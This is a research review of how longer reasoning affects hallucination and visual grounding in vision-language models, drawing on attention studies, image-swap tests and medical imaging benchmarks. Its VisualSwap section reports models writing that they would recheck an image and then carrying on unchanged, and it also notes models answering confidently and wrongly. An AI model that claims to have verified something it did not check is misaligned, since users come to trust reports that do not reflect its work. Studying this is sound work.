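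That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. At those average lengths, 17% of a long trace is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a short one, so the model did not settle on a wrong answer sooner, but it did reason for far longer afterwards. Showing that the early answer caused the later confidence would require deliberately inserting that answer, as Lyu, Shi and Wang did with false statements about pictures and passages. Models in their test usually recovered when they had a passage to check, but a model answering from memory has no such passage.

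Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what reasoning can achieve here. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the trained model holds an amount of information *I* about which is correct. Without outside sources, however long it reasons,

probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

If a model is asked for someone's birthday, with 365 possible dates, and knows nothing about it, the bound is 88%. The bound is loose, because a guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but reasoning still cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. The bound does not imply that longer reasoning will cause more hallucinations. That depends on whether the model keeps declining to answer.

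Reasoning can help a model recall a fact that it has stored. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes research from Google and the Technion, which estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but often could not recall them directly. Reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models had failed to recall. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, because they mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning and note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

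### More effort in newer models, and with search

More reasoning can reduce invented claims. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared the references that GPT-5.5 produced for 1,000 papers at low and high effort. The average share that the researchers could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, so the unverified share fell by 30%.

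The benefit was larger when GPT-5 mini could search. On a benchmark of hard-to-find information, Zhao and colleagues found that more reasoning with a search tool raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucinations by more than 10 points. But a model that reasons longer with a search tool can also gather more evidence, so the gain does not show that thinking longer about the same passages would help.

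The firm Artificial Analysis tests recall in the newest models with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and refusals have no effect. In one set of results, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. In a later set, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at its maximum setting and 67% at the one below. These comparisons cover only settings near the top of each model's range, where an extra step of effort seems to make little difference to recall.

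Differences between models are much larger. Claude Fable 5.1's main score was 46, which together with its 68% accuracy implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and declined 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) puts its hallucination rate at 4.2%. If that is a share of all questions, the model answered about 58% correctly and declined 38%. The figure may instead be a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is how arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) describes the benchmark's hallucination rate. In that case, it answered about 56% correctly and 2% wrongly, and declined 42%. Either way, Gemini 4 Carbon seems no better than Claude Fable 5.1 at answering the questions correctly, but far more likely to decline those it can't answer.

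Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of questions that people find easy. They found that extra reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

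## Tests of whether models look again, and what attention measurements show

The leading explanation for errors late in a reasoning trace is that the model gives a smaller share of its attention to the image as the trace grows, so it relies increasingly on its own text. The share does fall, but partly because there is more text to attend to, and researchers disagree about whether models attend less to the image when they hallucinate. Tests that change the image or the text partway through give clearer evidence. After researchers swapped the image, models often continued as if it had not changed, even when they had written that they would check it again. They did much better when a user asked them to check.

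### Why the visual attention share falls

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. *RAVE* (2026) describes a similar decline on tasks ranging from reading dense text to interpreting physics diagrams.

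Some decline is unavoidable, because the attention weights add up to one. The model calculates them from a score *s* for each earlier token, using a function called softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

The sum covers every token so far, so each new token adds a term while the number of image tokens stays fixed. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that this dilutes the image's share. If all the scores are equal, the share is the number of image tokens divided by the number of all tokens. With 1,000 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, it starts at 91% and falls to about 20% after the model has written 4,000 tokens.

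The size of the fall depends on the image and the scores. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a 4K photograph that takes up about 8,100 tokens. The table compares this case with a smaller image and with a model that gives each image token a tenth of the weight of a text token. The prompt has 100 tokens in every case.

| Tokens written | 1,000 image tokens, equal weights | 8,100 image tokens, equal weights | 1,000 image tokens, a tenth of the weight each |
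|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 88% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 66% | 2% |

Within each column, the model's preference between an image token and a text token stays the same, so a falling share does not by itself show that a model has begun to neglect the image. But the scores also seem to change. With equal scores, the share would be highest at the first token, whereas the measured share rises before it falls.

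Dilution could still do harm, but it doesn't prevent a model from finding a detail late in a trace. Attention weight grows exponentially with a token's score, so an image token that scores 7 points above the text tokens gets as much weight as about 1,100 of them.

### Whether models attend less to the image when they hallucinate

Most researchers have tested this on captions, counting a word as hallucinated if it names an object that is not in the image. Many used the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but reached opposite conclusions. It is an older open-weight model that does not write long reasoning traces.

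In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated objects clustered late in the text, where the visual attention share was low, and were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest share.

In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, which does not write a reasoning trace first. The reasoning models gave the image less attention and hallucinated more. However, a model that reasons first also has its own reasoning text to process when it answers, and that added text alone would lower the image's share of attention. Differences in training could also explain the extra hallucinations.

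Other researchers found similar amounts of attention to the image whether or not the model hallucinated. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and measured attention in the layers where it focused most on the image. Real and hallucinated objects got similar amounts. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, found no significant drop in total visual attention for hallucinated outputs.

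Visual attention can even peak when a model's answer is wrong. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It was not, but the model answered yes, and its visual attention peaked at the layer where it was most confident in that answer. Across a larger set of hallucinated answers, the layer with the most visual attention favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence than the example, because the set contained only questions the model went on to get wrong.

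*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a diffusion model, which fills in its answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In this test, every answer token could attend to the full sequence on every pass. The same amount of other text therefore competed with the image for attention whether a word came early or late in the answer. Attention to the image was nearly identical for hallucinated and correct words.

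### Comparing words at the same position

Much of the disagreement may come from where hallucinated words appear. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 photographs. On average, the model attended more to the image when generating words for real objects than for hallucinated ones. When the researchers compared words at the same position in the caption, this difference disappeared or reversed at most positions.

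This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within each group. Suppose the visual attention share is 30% for real objects and 32% for hallucinated ones early in a caption, and 10% and 12% late in the caption. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the hallucinated ones come late, the averages are 26% for real objects and 16% for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated objects have the lower average even though their share is higher in both parts of the caption.

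Models also attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they repeat it, and they repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, they found almost no difference in attention to the image between real and hallucinated objects. Goel and colleagues got a similar result in their chart study, which also compared points at the same position.

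Li and colleagues did not separate attention from position, so their finding could arise even if low attention had no effect on accuracy. But another result is harder to explain by dilution. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), raw attention scores, taken before softmax turns them into shares, predicted hallucination across about 3,000 object mentions. Adding text does not dilute raw scores, though late words may have lower scores for other reasons.

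*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measured how much each word depended on the image rather than how much attention the image got. In 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hallucinated words depended on the image significantly less than other words did. This fits the language-prior explanation. It is also compatible with equal attention, because a model can attend to an image without its next word depending much on what the image shows.

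A correlation between low attention and hallucination can help a developer flag suspect words, even if attention is not the cause. To show that low attention causes errors, researchers have to change the attention and check whether the answers improve. A lack of correlation does not rule out a link, because each layer of a model has many attention heads that calculate their own weights, and an average over all of them can hide a change in the few that matter.

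### Where the attention goes

Wang, Wu and Wang looked for those few heads in Qwen3.5-4B, using questions about small details in high-resolution images. They first checked whether the encoded images kept those details. On two of the benchmarks, the model answered 60.7% of questions correctly when given only the image tokens covering the relevant object, and 60.1% when given the whole image. The encoded images therefore contained the details, and the model's difficulty was in picking them out.

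The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant object. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. This is an intervention, so it is good evidence that the model's accuracy depends on these heads.

The share of the heads' visual attention that fell on the relevant object dropped by a quarter from the beginning of the reasoning trace to the end. This measure leaves out attention to text, so dilution by the growing text cannot explain the drop. This decline is some of the best evidence that grounding fades during reasoning.

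But the drop may partly reflect what models write at different stages. When the model stated a visual fact, these heads gave the relevant object about three times as much attention as an equally large piece of background. When it gave the final answer, they favoured neither, presumably because the answer followed from facts it had already written down. If the end of a trace has more conclusions and fewer descriptions, average focus will fall even if the model attends to the relevant object just as strongly each time it describes something.

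Wang and colleagues report that increasing the total attention on the image did not help, because the heads needed to attend to the right place. Several studies of hallucination also suggest that the pattern of attention matters, rather than the amount. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) found that attention was more spread out for hallucinated objects in three models, and Li and colleagues found the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

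In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the differences between two nearly identical images. In some failures, the model hardly attended to the part that had changed. In others, it attended to the right part but still described it wrongly. The researchers attribute the first type of failure to fading visual attention, but that cannot explain the second.

To test what hallucinated words depended on, researchers in the study of 500 photographs hid the parts of the image that LLaVA-1.5-7B had attended to most when it wrote a hallucinated word, then had it describe the image again. About two-thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, including a bowl that the model had seen in a blurry, round patch. The model repeated the other third, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, and its attention moved to another part of the image.

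Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations that persist when part of the image is hidden come from expectations about what usually appears together. If so, language priors account for a minority of all the hallucinations, and most are misreadings of something visible. The two-thirds attributed to misreadings could be too high, because hiding part of the image may have removed some words only by changing the rest of the description.

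### Swapping the image after the model has reasoned

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the text changes. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the image halfway through a model's reasoning. Accuracy on difficult mathematics questions with pictures fell only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model may have stopped using the image by then, or it may have already written down everything it needed from it.

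Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, avoided that ambiguity by replacing the image with one that had a different answer. Their test, VisualSwap, uses 800 pairs of similar images, such as two geometry diagrams in which an angle is 60° in one and 50° in the other. It has these steps:

- The model reasons about the first image and reaches an answer.
- The researchers replace the image but keep the question and everything the model has written.
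- They add a sentence to the model's own text, such as "Wait, let me check the figure again".
- The model continues from there and gives a final answer, which counts as correct only if it fits the new image.

After swapping the image, the researchers ran the whole input through the model again so that it encoded the new image. In a variant, they ended the model's response and added a user message asking it to check the image again. The table gives the share of answers that were correct for the new image.

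| Model | New image from the start | Swapped, model's own check | Swapped, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1% and recovered to 85.4% when the user asked. One of the paper's tables reverses the labels for the two sets of images, and by that table the fall would be about 50 points instead of 55. The reasoning ("Thinking") versions of models fell much further than the instruct versions of the same models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

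Shi and colleagues also replaced the first image with a completely unrelated one. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking noticed the change in only 35.6% of cases after its own check, but in 98.3% after a user's request, so the similarity of the images does not explain the failure.

The added sentence does not explain the results either. They were similar with ten different wordings, and also when the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written something like "wait" on its own. The thinking versions wrote such words in 93–97% of their traces.

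### Whether longer traces make the failure worse

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the original reasoning they kept. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's average accuracy over the four benchmarks was 88.8% when they kept none of it, 67.5% with the first quarter, about 41% with three quarters and 34.1% with all of it.

They take this as evidence that longer reasoning makes the model rely less on the image. But the later parts of a trace also contain more conclusions about the old image, including the answer. A model might ignore the new image because its text already contains an answer, not because the text is long. Padding the trace with neutral text while keeping its conclusions the same would help separate these explanations.

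Comparing the thinking and instruct versions has a similar problem, since they differ in training as well as in how much they write. Still, the thinking version of the largest model stuck closely to its earlier text. It had misread or misreasoned about the first image on 125 questions. After the swap, it was still wrong on 80 of them, and on 72 of those 80 it repeated exactly the same error.

### Why a user's request works better

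The user's request is much the same as the model's own check, and the model has the same image and earlier reasoning available in both cases. The model can therefore use the new image even after a long reasoning trace, but it usually doesn't when it is continuing its own text.

To find out what made the difference, Shi and colleagues tested parts of the request separately on Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking. Accuracy was 37.9% when they added only the markers that separate a user's message from the model's response, hardly better than with the model's own check. It was 47.8% when they placed an alarming message about an image mismatch inside the model's own response. Accuracy came close to full recovery only with a meaningful request in a separate user message. This may be because models have learned to answer a user's message with a new solution, but to follow "let me check" with a short confirmation.

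The researchers attribute the difference to attention, because attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own check. In one layer of the largest thinking model, the attention score rose from 0.65 to 2.85 after the request and from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own check. The final scores differed much less than the increases did, and in another layer they were almost identical. Accuracy was 85.4% after the request and 34.1% after the model's own check, so the amount of attention seems unlikely to explain most of the gap in accuracy.

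Low attention to the image does seem to explain some of the errors. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image after the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, and the instruct version's rose from 46.6% to 54.5%. Changing the attention directly gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. The change may have helped here, but not in the experiments with small details, because here the model had to overcome a long text that contradicted the image. Extra weight on the image helps with that, but it would not help the model choose the right few tokens out of thousands.

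### How far a swapped image resembles ordinary use

In ordinary use, the image stays the same, so a model that relies on its earlier description saves effort and is usually relying on something correct. People might also miss a swap they had no reason to expect. Shi and colleagues' five volunteers found all the differences, but they had both images and knew to look for differences, so their results do not show how people would do on the test the models took.

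The problem matters when the first reading was wrong and only another look would correct it. VisualSwap does not measure how often that happens. Lyu, Shi and Wang's experiment with false statements is closer to that situation, because the image stayed the same. Both experiments suggest that a model's own text can outweigh the image when the two disagree.

VisualSwap is better evidence about how far to trust a phrase like "let me check the figure again." By the test of grounding used here, a model that claims to have rechecked the image should reach a different result when the image is different, and these models often did not. The phrase is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has verified anything.

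The results may not apply to the leading commercial models. VisualSwap requires adding text inside a model's response, which the developers of these models do not allow, and some also hide the full reasoning. Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash only by making the request as a user. It got 86.1% right, compared with 88.5% without a swap. So it can use a new image when a user asks, as the open-weight models can, but nobody could test whether it would do so on its own.

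### When a model's own statements conflict

Ma and colleagues studied what four reasoning models wrote about unaltered images. In 42% of the traces, the model made two incompatible statements about the same detail and presented both as observations. One example is the beach sign that the model described as pointing left and then right. The 42% excludes cases in which the model explicitly corrected itself, which occurred in only 9% of the traces. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the conflicts from the text, and human annotators agreed with it on 98.7% of the 800 traces they checked.

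From one look to the next, the model's statement changed from right to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to right 4.0% of the time. Later looks therefore introduced about as many errors as they removed, so accuracy hardly changed from the first mention to the last. Only 20% of traces contained a look that added new information.

When the statements conflicted, the final answer usually agreed with the later one. If a correct statement came first and a wrong one later, the answer matched the wrong one in 68.9% of cases and the correct one in 24.6%. If the correct statement came later, the answer matched it in 81.4%. This does not prove that order matters, because the model may already have been moving towards an answer and written a statement to fit it.

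To test the effect of order, Ma and colleagues took one correct and one wrong statement from a trace, added both to the end of the trace and let the model answer. They repeated this with the two statements swapped.

| Statements added at the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 20.9% |
| Wrong, then correct | 82.8% |
| Correct, then unrelated | 89.4% |
| Wrong, then unrelated | 13.9% |

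The last two rows show that the models don't just use whatever is closest to the answer. When an unrelated statement came last, the answer followed the earlier, relevant one. An earlier statement lost its influence only when a later one contradicted it. Rewording the statements made almost no difference, so the models were not just responding to repeated sentences.

This is compatible with VisualSwap, where models stuck to what they had written earlier. After a swap, a model often repeats its old description, so its text contains no later statement that contradicts the old one. In both experiments, the answer depends heavily on the latest relevant description in the text, whether or not it matches the image.

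Following the latest statement does not necessarily make long reasoning worse on average. In about 11% of all the traces Ma and colleagues studied, the answer agreed with a wrong statement that came after a correct one. In about 12%, it agreed with a correct statement that came after a wrong one. These cases nearly cancel out, which fits the small changes in overall accuracy when experiments cut reasoning short. A particular answer can still depend on which statement came last.

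The models could often choose correctly if the conflict was pointed out to them. Ma and colleagues added a sentence identifying the detail on which the statements conflicted, but not which statement was right. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 66.6% when the wrong statement came last. It hardly changed, at 81.8%, when the correct statement came last, so the models were not simply switching to the other statement. The researchers used this result to develop PINC, a method that automatically detects such conflicts and notifies the model before it answers.

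## Medical image tests of AI models, using clinicians' error categories

Researchers who test AI models on medical scans have borrowed radiologists' error categories, so their results allow the most direct comparison between clinicians and models. Telling models to reason step by step usually made them less accurate on short questions about medical images, while extra reasoning made almost no difference on a set of hard radiology cases. Some of the categories apply to models better than others. A missed tumour is the same error for a clinician or a model, but a reviewer who labels a model's written reasoning "anchoring" is describing the text, not a process that anyone has measured.

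### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam* (RadLE; Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 hard cases, each with a single X-ray, CT or MRI image and one clear diagnosis that a specialist could reach without the patient's history. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact answer scored 1 and a partly correct one scored 0.5.

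The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

Newer models soon did much better. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases through a web interface, and an average of 57% over three runs at a high reasoning setting. Whether it surpassed the trainees depends on which of their scores is right. The original paper gives them 45% overall, but its separate scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays work out at 56% overall.

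The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating with each diagnosis. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the experts. Much of the gap in scores between experts and models therefore seems to come from confident wrong answers rather than a lack of right ones.

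In the 2025 tests, the researchers also ran GPT-5 at three reasoning settings. It scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 29 to 66 seconds. With 50 cases, a one-point gain equals half a case, the credit for one partly correct diagnosis. The comparison could easily have missed a gain or loss of several points, but it is evidence against a large effect in either direction, much like the experiment in which Canadian residents were told to reflect.

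### How the researchers classified errors

Datta and colleagues adapted a scheme for radiologists' errors, drawing on Kim and Mansfield's, and illustrated it with GPT-5's reasoning traces.

| Type | Error | Example from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missed finding | Did not mention a ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) that ballooned into the bladder |
| Perceptual | Invented finding | Reported many cysts in normal kidneys in the same image |
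| Perceptual | Wrong location | Described a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Interpretive | Misinterpreted finding | Described a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint |
| Interpretive | Premature closure | Diagnosed a different brain disorder from one feature of a case of Joubert syndrome |
| Communication | Conclusion contradicts findings | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

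They also list four biases that may influence these errors: anchoring or confirmation bias, availability bias, inattentional bias (neglecting part of the image) and framing effects from the wording of the prompt. They call these "observed tendencies" rather than established mechanisms. They write that perceptual errors, especially missed findings, were prevalent, but they don't give counts for any type of error.

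### Step-by-step reasoning on medical images

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on five sets of questions about medical images. One prompt asked for a single word or phrase, and the other told the model to reason step by step before answering. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
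| Grok-4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set, and raised it by 0.08 points in the other. But on general benchmarks, reasoning consistently helped Qwen3-VL-8B.

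Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to weak initial perception. Signs of disease are often subtle, so a model may describe them wrongly at the start of its reasoning. Reasoning from that description can then amplify the mistake.

To test this, they gradually blurred the images. Accuracy fell much faster with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers. It also fell further when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They conclude that reasoning is more sensitive to poor perception, and that direct answers look robust partly because the models can guess from the question.

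By the test of grounding used here, though, this result favours reasoning, whereas drift would produce the opposite result. The larger fall on missing images could also have another cause. A model that reasons may write that it has no usable image and decline to answer, which would count as wrong, while a model that must reply in one phrase will probably guess and sometimes be right.

Wu and colleagues then tested two ways of improving the models' perception without retraining them. They gave the models the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image, a description of the image from an expert-level model, or both. They used SLAKE, the only one of the five question sets that included boxes.

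| Model | Direct, no aid | Step by step, no aid | Direct, both aids | Step by step, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

With both aids, reasoning caught up with direct answers for three of the four models, but it was never more than 0.2 points ahead. With the description alone, direct answers stayed ahead for all four. Better perception seems to remove most of the harm from reasoning on these questions without making reasoning useful.

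This fits the explanation based on weak perception, but it isn't direct evidence that reasoning amplifies early mistakes. A good description may contain the answer, and then both prompts would produce similar scores whatever caused the original gap. A better test would follow individual traces and check whether a wrong early description led to more errors later. The remedy also needs someone or something that already knows where to look, because incorrect boxes and descriptions severely reduced accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

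Perception may not explain the whole loss of accuracy either. Hulu-Med-7B was the most accurate model when answering directly, but its accuracy fell the most with reasoning. It may have learned to give short answers to this kind of question, so prompting it to reason at length could lower its accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the image.

### Visual claims and unchanged answers

A model's answer may not depend on the scan, even when it is correct and includes a detailed description. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 400 medical questions, each asked with the right image, a blank image and a random image from the same question set. One version had no extra medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning on medical questions, one with text alone and one with images.

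The models made new claims about what the image showed in 68–74% of their responses. In 38–43% of all responses, they made such a claim but gave the same answer when the researchers swapped in a random image. These were 53–61% of the responses with a visual claim.

In one test, the researchers asked whether a patient's liver was normal but replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but then wrote that the liver appeared normal in size and shape. The version trained with images answered that it could not tell.

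The percentages probably overstate how many claims were ungrounded. Two patients can both have a normal liver, so "yes" may be the right answer for both the original image and the random one. The measure also doesn't account for changes in the description, so a model that described both images correctly would still count as ungrounded if its answer stayed the same. VisualSwap avoided the first problem by pairing images with different answers.

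Comparing the versions is more informative because all three answered the same questions. Reinforcement learning with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, about nine more right answers. But the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. The researchers did not vary the length of reasoning, so this is evidence of weak grounding rather than drift.

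### Persuasive explanations

Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by adding correct text to the prompt, but plausible, incorrect text can lower it. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested models on combined PET and CT scans from cancer patients. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The models had to judge whether a statement was consistent with the scan it accompanied. In some tests, the researchers added an explanation, written by a clinician or a language model, that could make an incorrect statement sound plausible. The table shows the share of incorrect statements that each model rejected.

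| Model | No explanation | AI-written explanation | Clinician-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Explanations by clinicians misled MedM-VL 3D and both Gemini models, while AI-written ones did little or no harm. Med-Flamingo showed the opposite pattern, and MedM-VL 2D hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' explanations are more persuasive because they resemble the medical reports in the models' training data, but that would not explain Med-Flamingo's result.

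The models' high figures when given no explanation don't mean that they could recognise errors. Only about half of the statements that the Gemini models rejected were incorrect. Rejecting statements at random would do equally well if half of all the statements were incorrect, as in the two later steps of the benchmark. The Gemini models were probably rejecting nearly everything, and the clinicians' explanations made them more accepting. This looks more like a change of threshold, as when radiologists recalled fewer women late in a session, than a loss of ability to check the scan.

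Explanations affect human readers in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes research on chest imaging in which better explanations from a language model made readers more likely to accept its suggestions, whether correct or incorrect. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer incorrect suggestions.

### Whether models fail at perception or at reasoning

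Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, concluded that reasoning, not perception, is the models' main problem. Their benchmark, Neural-MedBench, has 120 difficult neurology cases that combine brain scans with medical records and clinical notes. Neurologists classified 51 of 100 wrong model responses as reasoning failures and 27 as perceptual failures. In the reasoning failures, the model identified the key findings but did not combine them into the right diagnosis.

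The choice of cases could explain much of the disagreement. In Radiology's Last Exam, the image alone is enough for the diagnosis, so a reader who recognises the abnormality needs little further reasoning. A neurology case with records and notes requires much more reasoning after that step. The notes may also mention findings that the model failed to see in the scan, which would make its perception look better than it was.

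The categories differ too. The neurologists classed the remaining 22% of errors as knowledge gaps, grounding errors or visual hallucinations. Datta and colleagues count invented findings as perceptual errors, and they might count some grounding errors that way too. By their definition, the perceptual share could be between 27% and 49%, depending on how many of the 22% were knowledge gaps.

Classifying errors from written responses adds further uncertainty. Suppose a model guesses a diagnosis from the patient's age and symptoms, then lists the findings that usually go with it. If the image happens to show those findings, a reviewer will credit the model with seeing them and call any later mistake a reasoning failure. If it doesn't, the reviewer will call the listed findings perceptual errors, even though the model listed them because of the diagnosis. GPT-5 may have misread the normal kidneys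 and so diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, or it may have settled on that disease first and described cysts to match. Students and residents also reported more signs that fitted a diagnosis when experimenters suggested it to them.

Testing each stage separately avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues asked models about anatomy, lesions, lesion features and diagnosis in four steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.98 out of 1 on anatomy and 0.72 or 0.73 on the other three. The score, F1, combines the share of incorrect statements that a model rejects with the share of its rejections that are right. In the last two steps, where half the statements were incorrect, a model that rejected everything would score 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore recognised body parts well, but was not much better than blanket rejection at judging lesion features. A model that judges those features poorly will make perceptual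 errors even if it reasons well.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested models on photographs and film scenes. When a recent model left something important out of its description, they asked it whether there was an object at that spot and what it was. If the model could name the object, they counted the omission as an error of understanding rather than perception. The recent models made almost no detection or recognition errors in these scenes, which supports the view that medical images pose a particular perceptual problem.

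Researchers could use the same questions on scans. But a question about a particular spot tells the model where to look, and a radiologist who had overlooked a nodule might also find it with that help.

### How well clinicians' categories fit models

Missed findings are the category that transfers best to models, because reviewers can check any report, whether by a radiologist or a model, for abnormalities that are visible in the image but left out. The causes of errors transfer less well, because a model has no gaze to track. When GPT-5 discussed an artefact in the spleen and failed to mention a scarred liver, the researchers called it inattentional bias. But the omission from the trace doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the scarring or detected it and gave it no weight. Reviewers can also easily check whether a model gave the wrong location for a finding, but not why it did.

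Invented findings have a less close parallel in human error. A radiologist's false alarm usually starts with real tissue that looks like a nodule. Some of a model's inventions also start with something in the image, such as the blurry patch that LLaVA-1.5-7B described as a bowl. Others have no visible source, such as the normal liver described from a chest X-ray. Both kinds get the same label, although sharper images might prevent the first and would not prevent the second. Covering the relevant part of the image can help distinguish them.

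The clinicians' category of misinterpretation applies fairly well to AI models when the model describes a finding correctly but names the wrong cause, as with the raised collarbone. A reviewer still has to establish that the description came from the image. Editing the image to remove the finding would test this.

Premature closure is harder to apply, because a model with one image and no history has no further information to gather. Datta and colleagues cite GPT-5's remark in the Joubert case that there were "no further explanations needed". But their prompt told the model to give only a diagnosis, without any explanation, so the model may have been repeating the instruction.

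Datta and colleagues also describe premature closure in an appendicitis case, where GPT-5's trace contained what they call an "extended internal debate". They write that GPT-5 went back and forth between two kinds of intussusception (in which one part of the bowel slides into another), moved on to Crohn disease and then returned to intussusception. It did not reliably identify the appendix. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swelling and got the diagnosis right. GPT-5's problem here looks like poor perception followed by a lot of deliberation, rather than too little deliberation.

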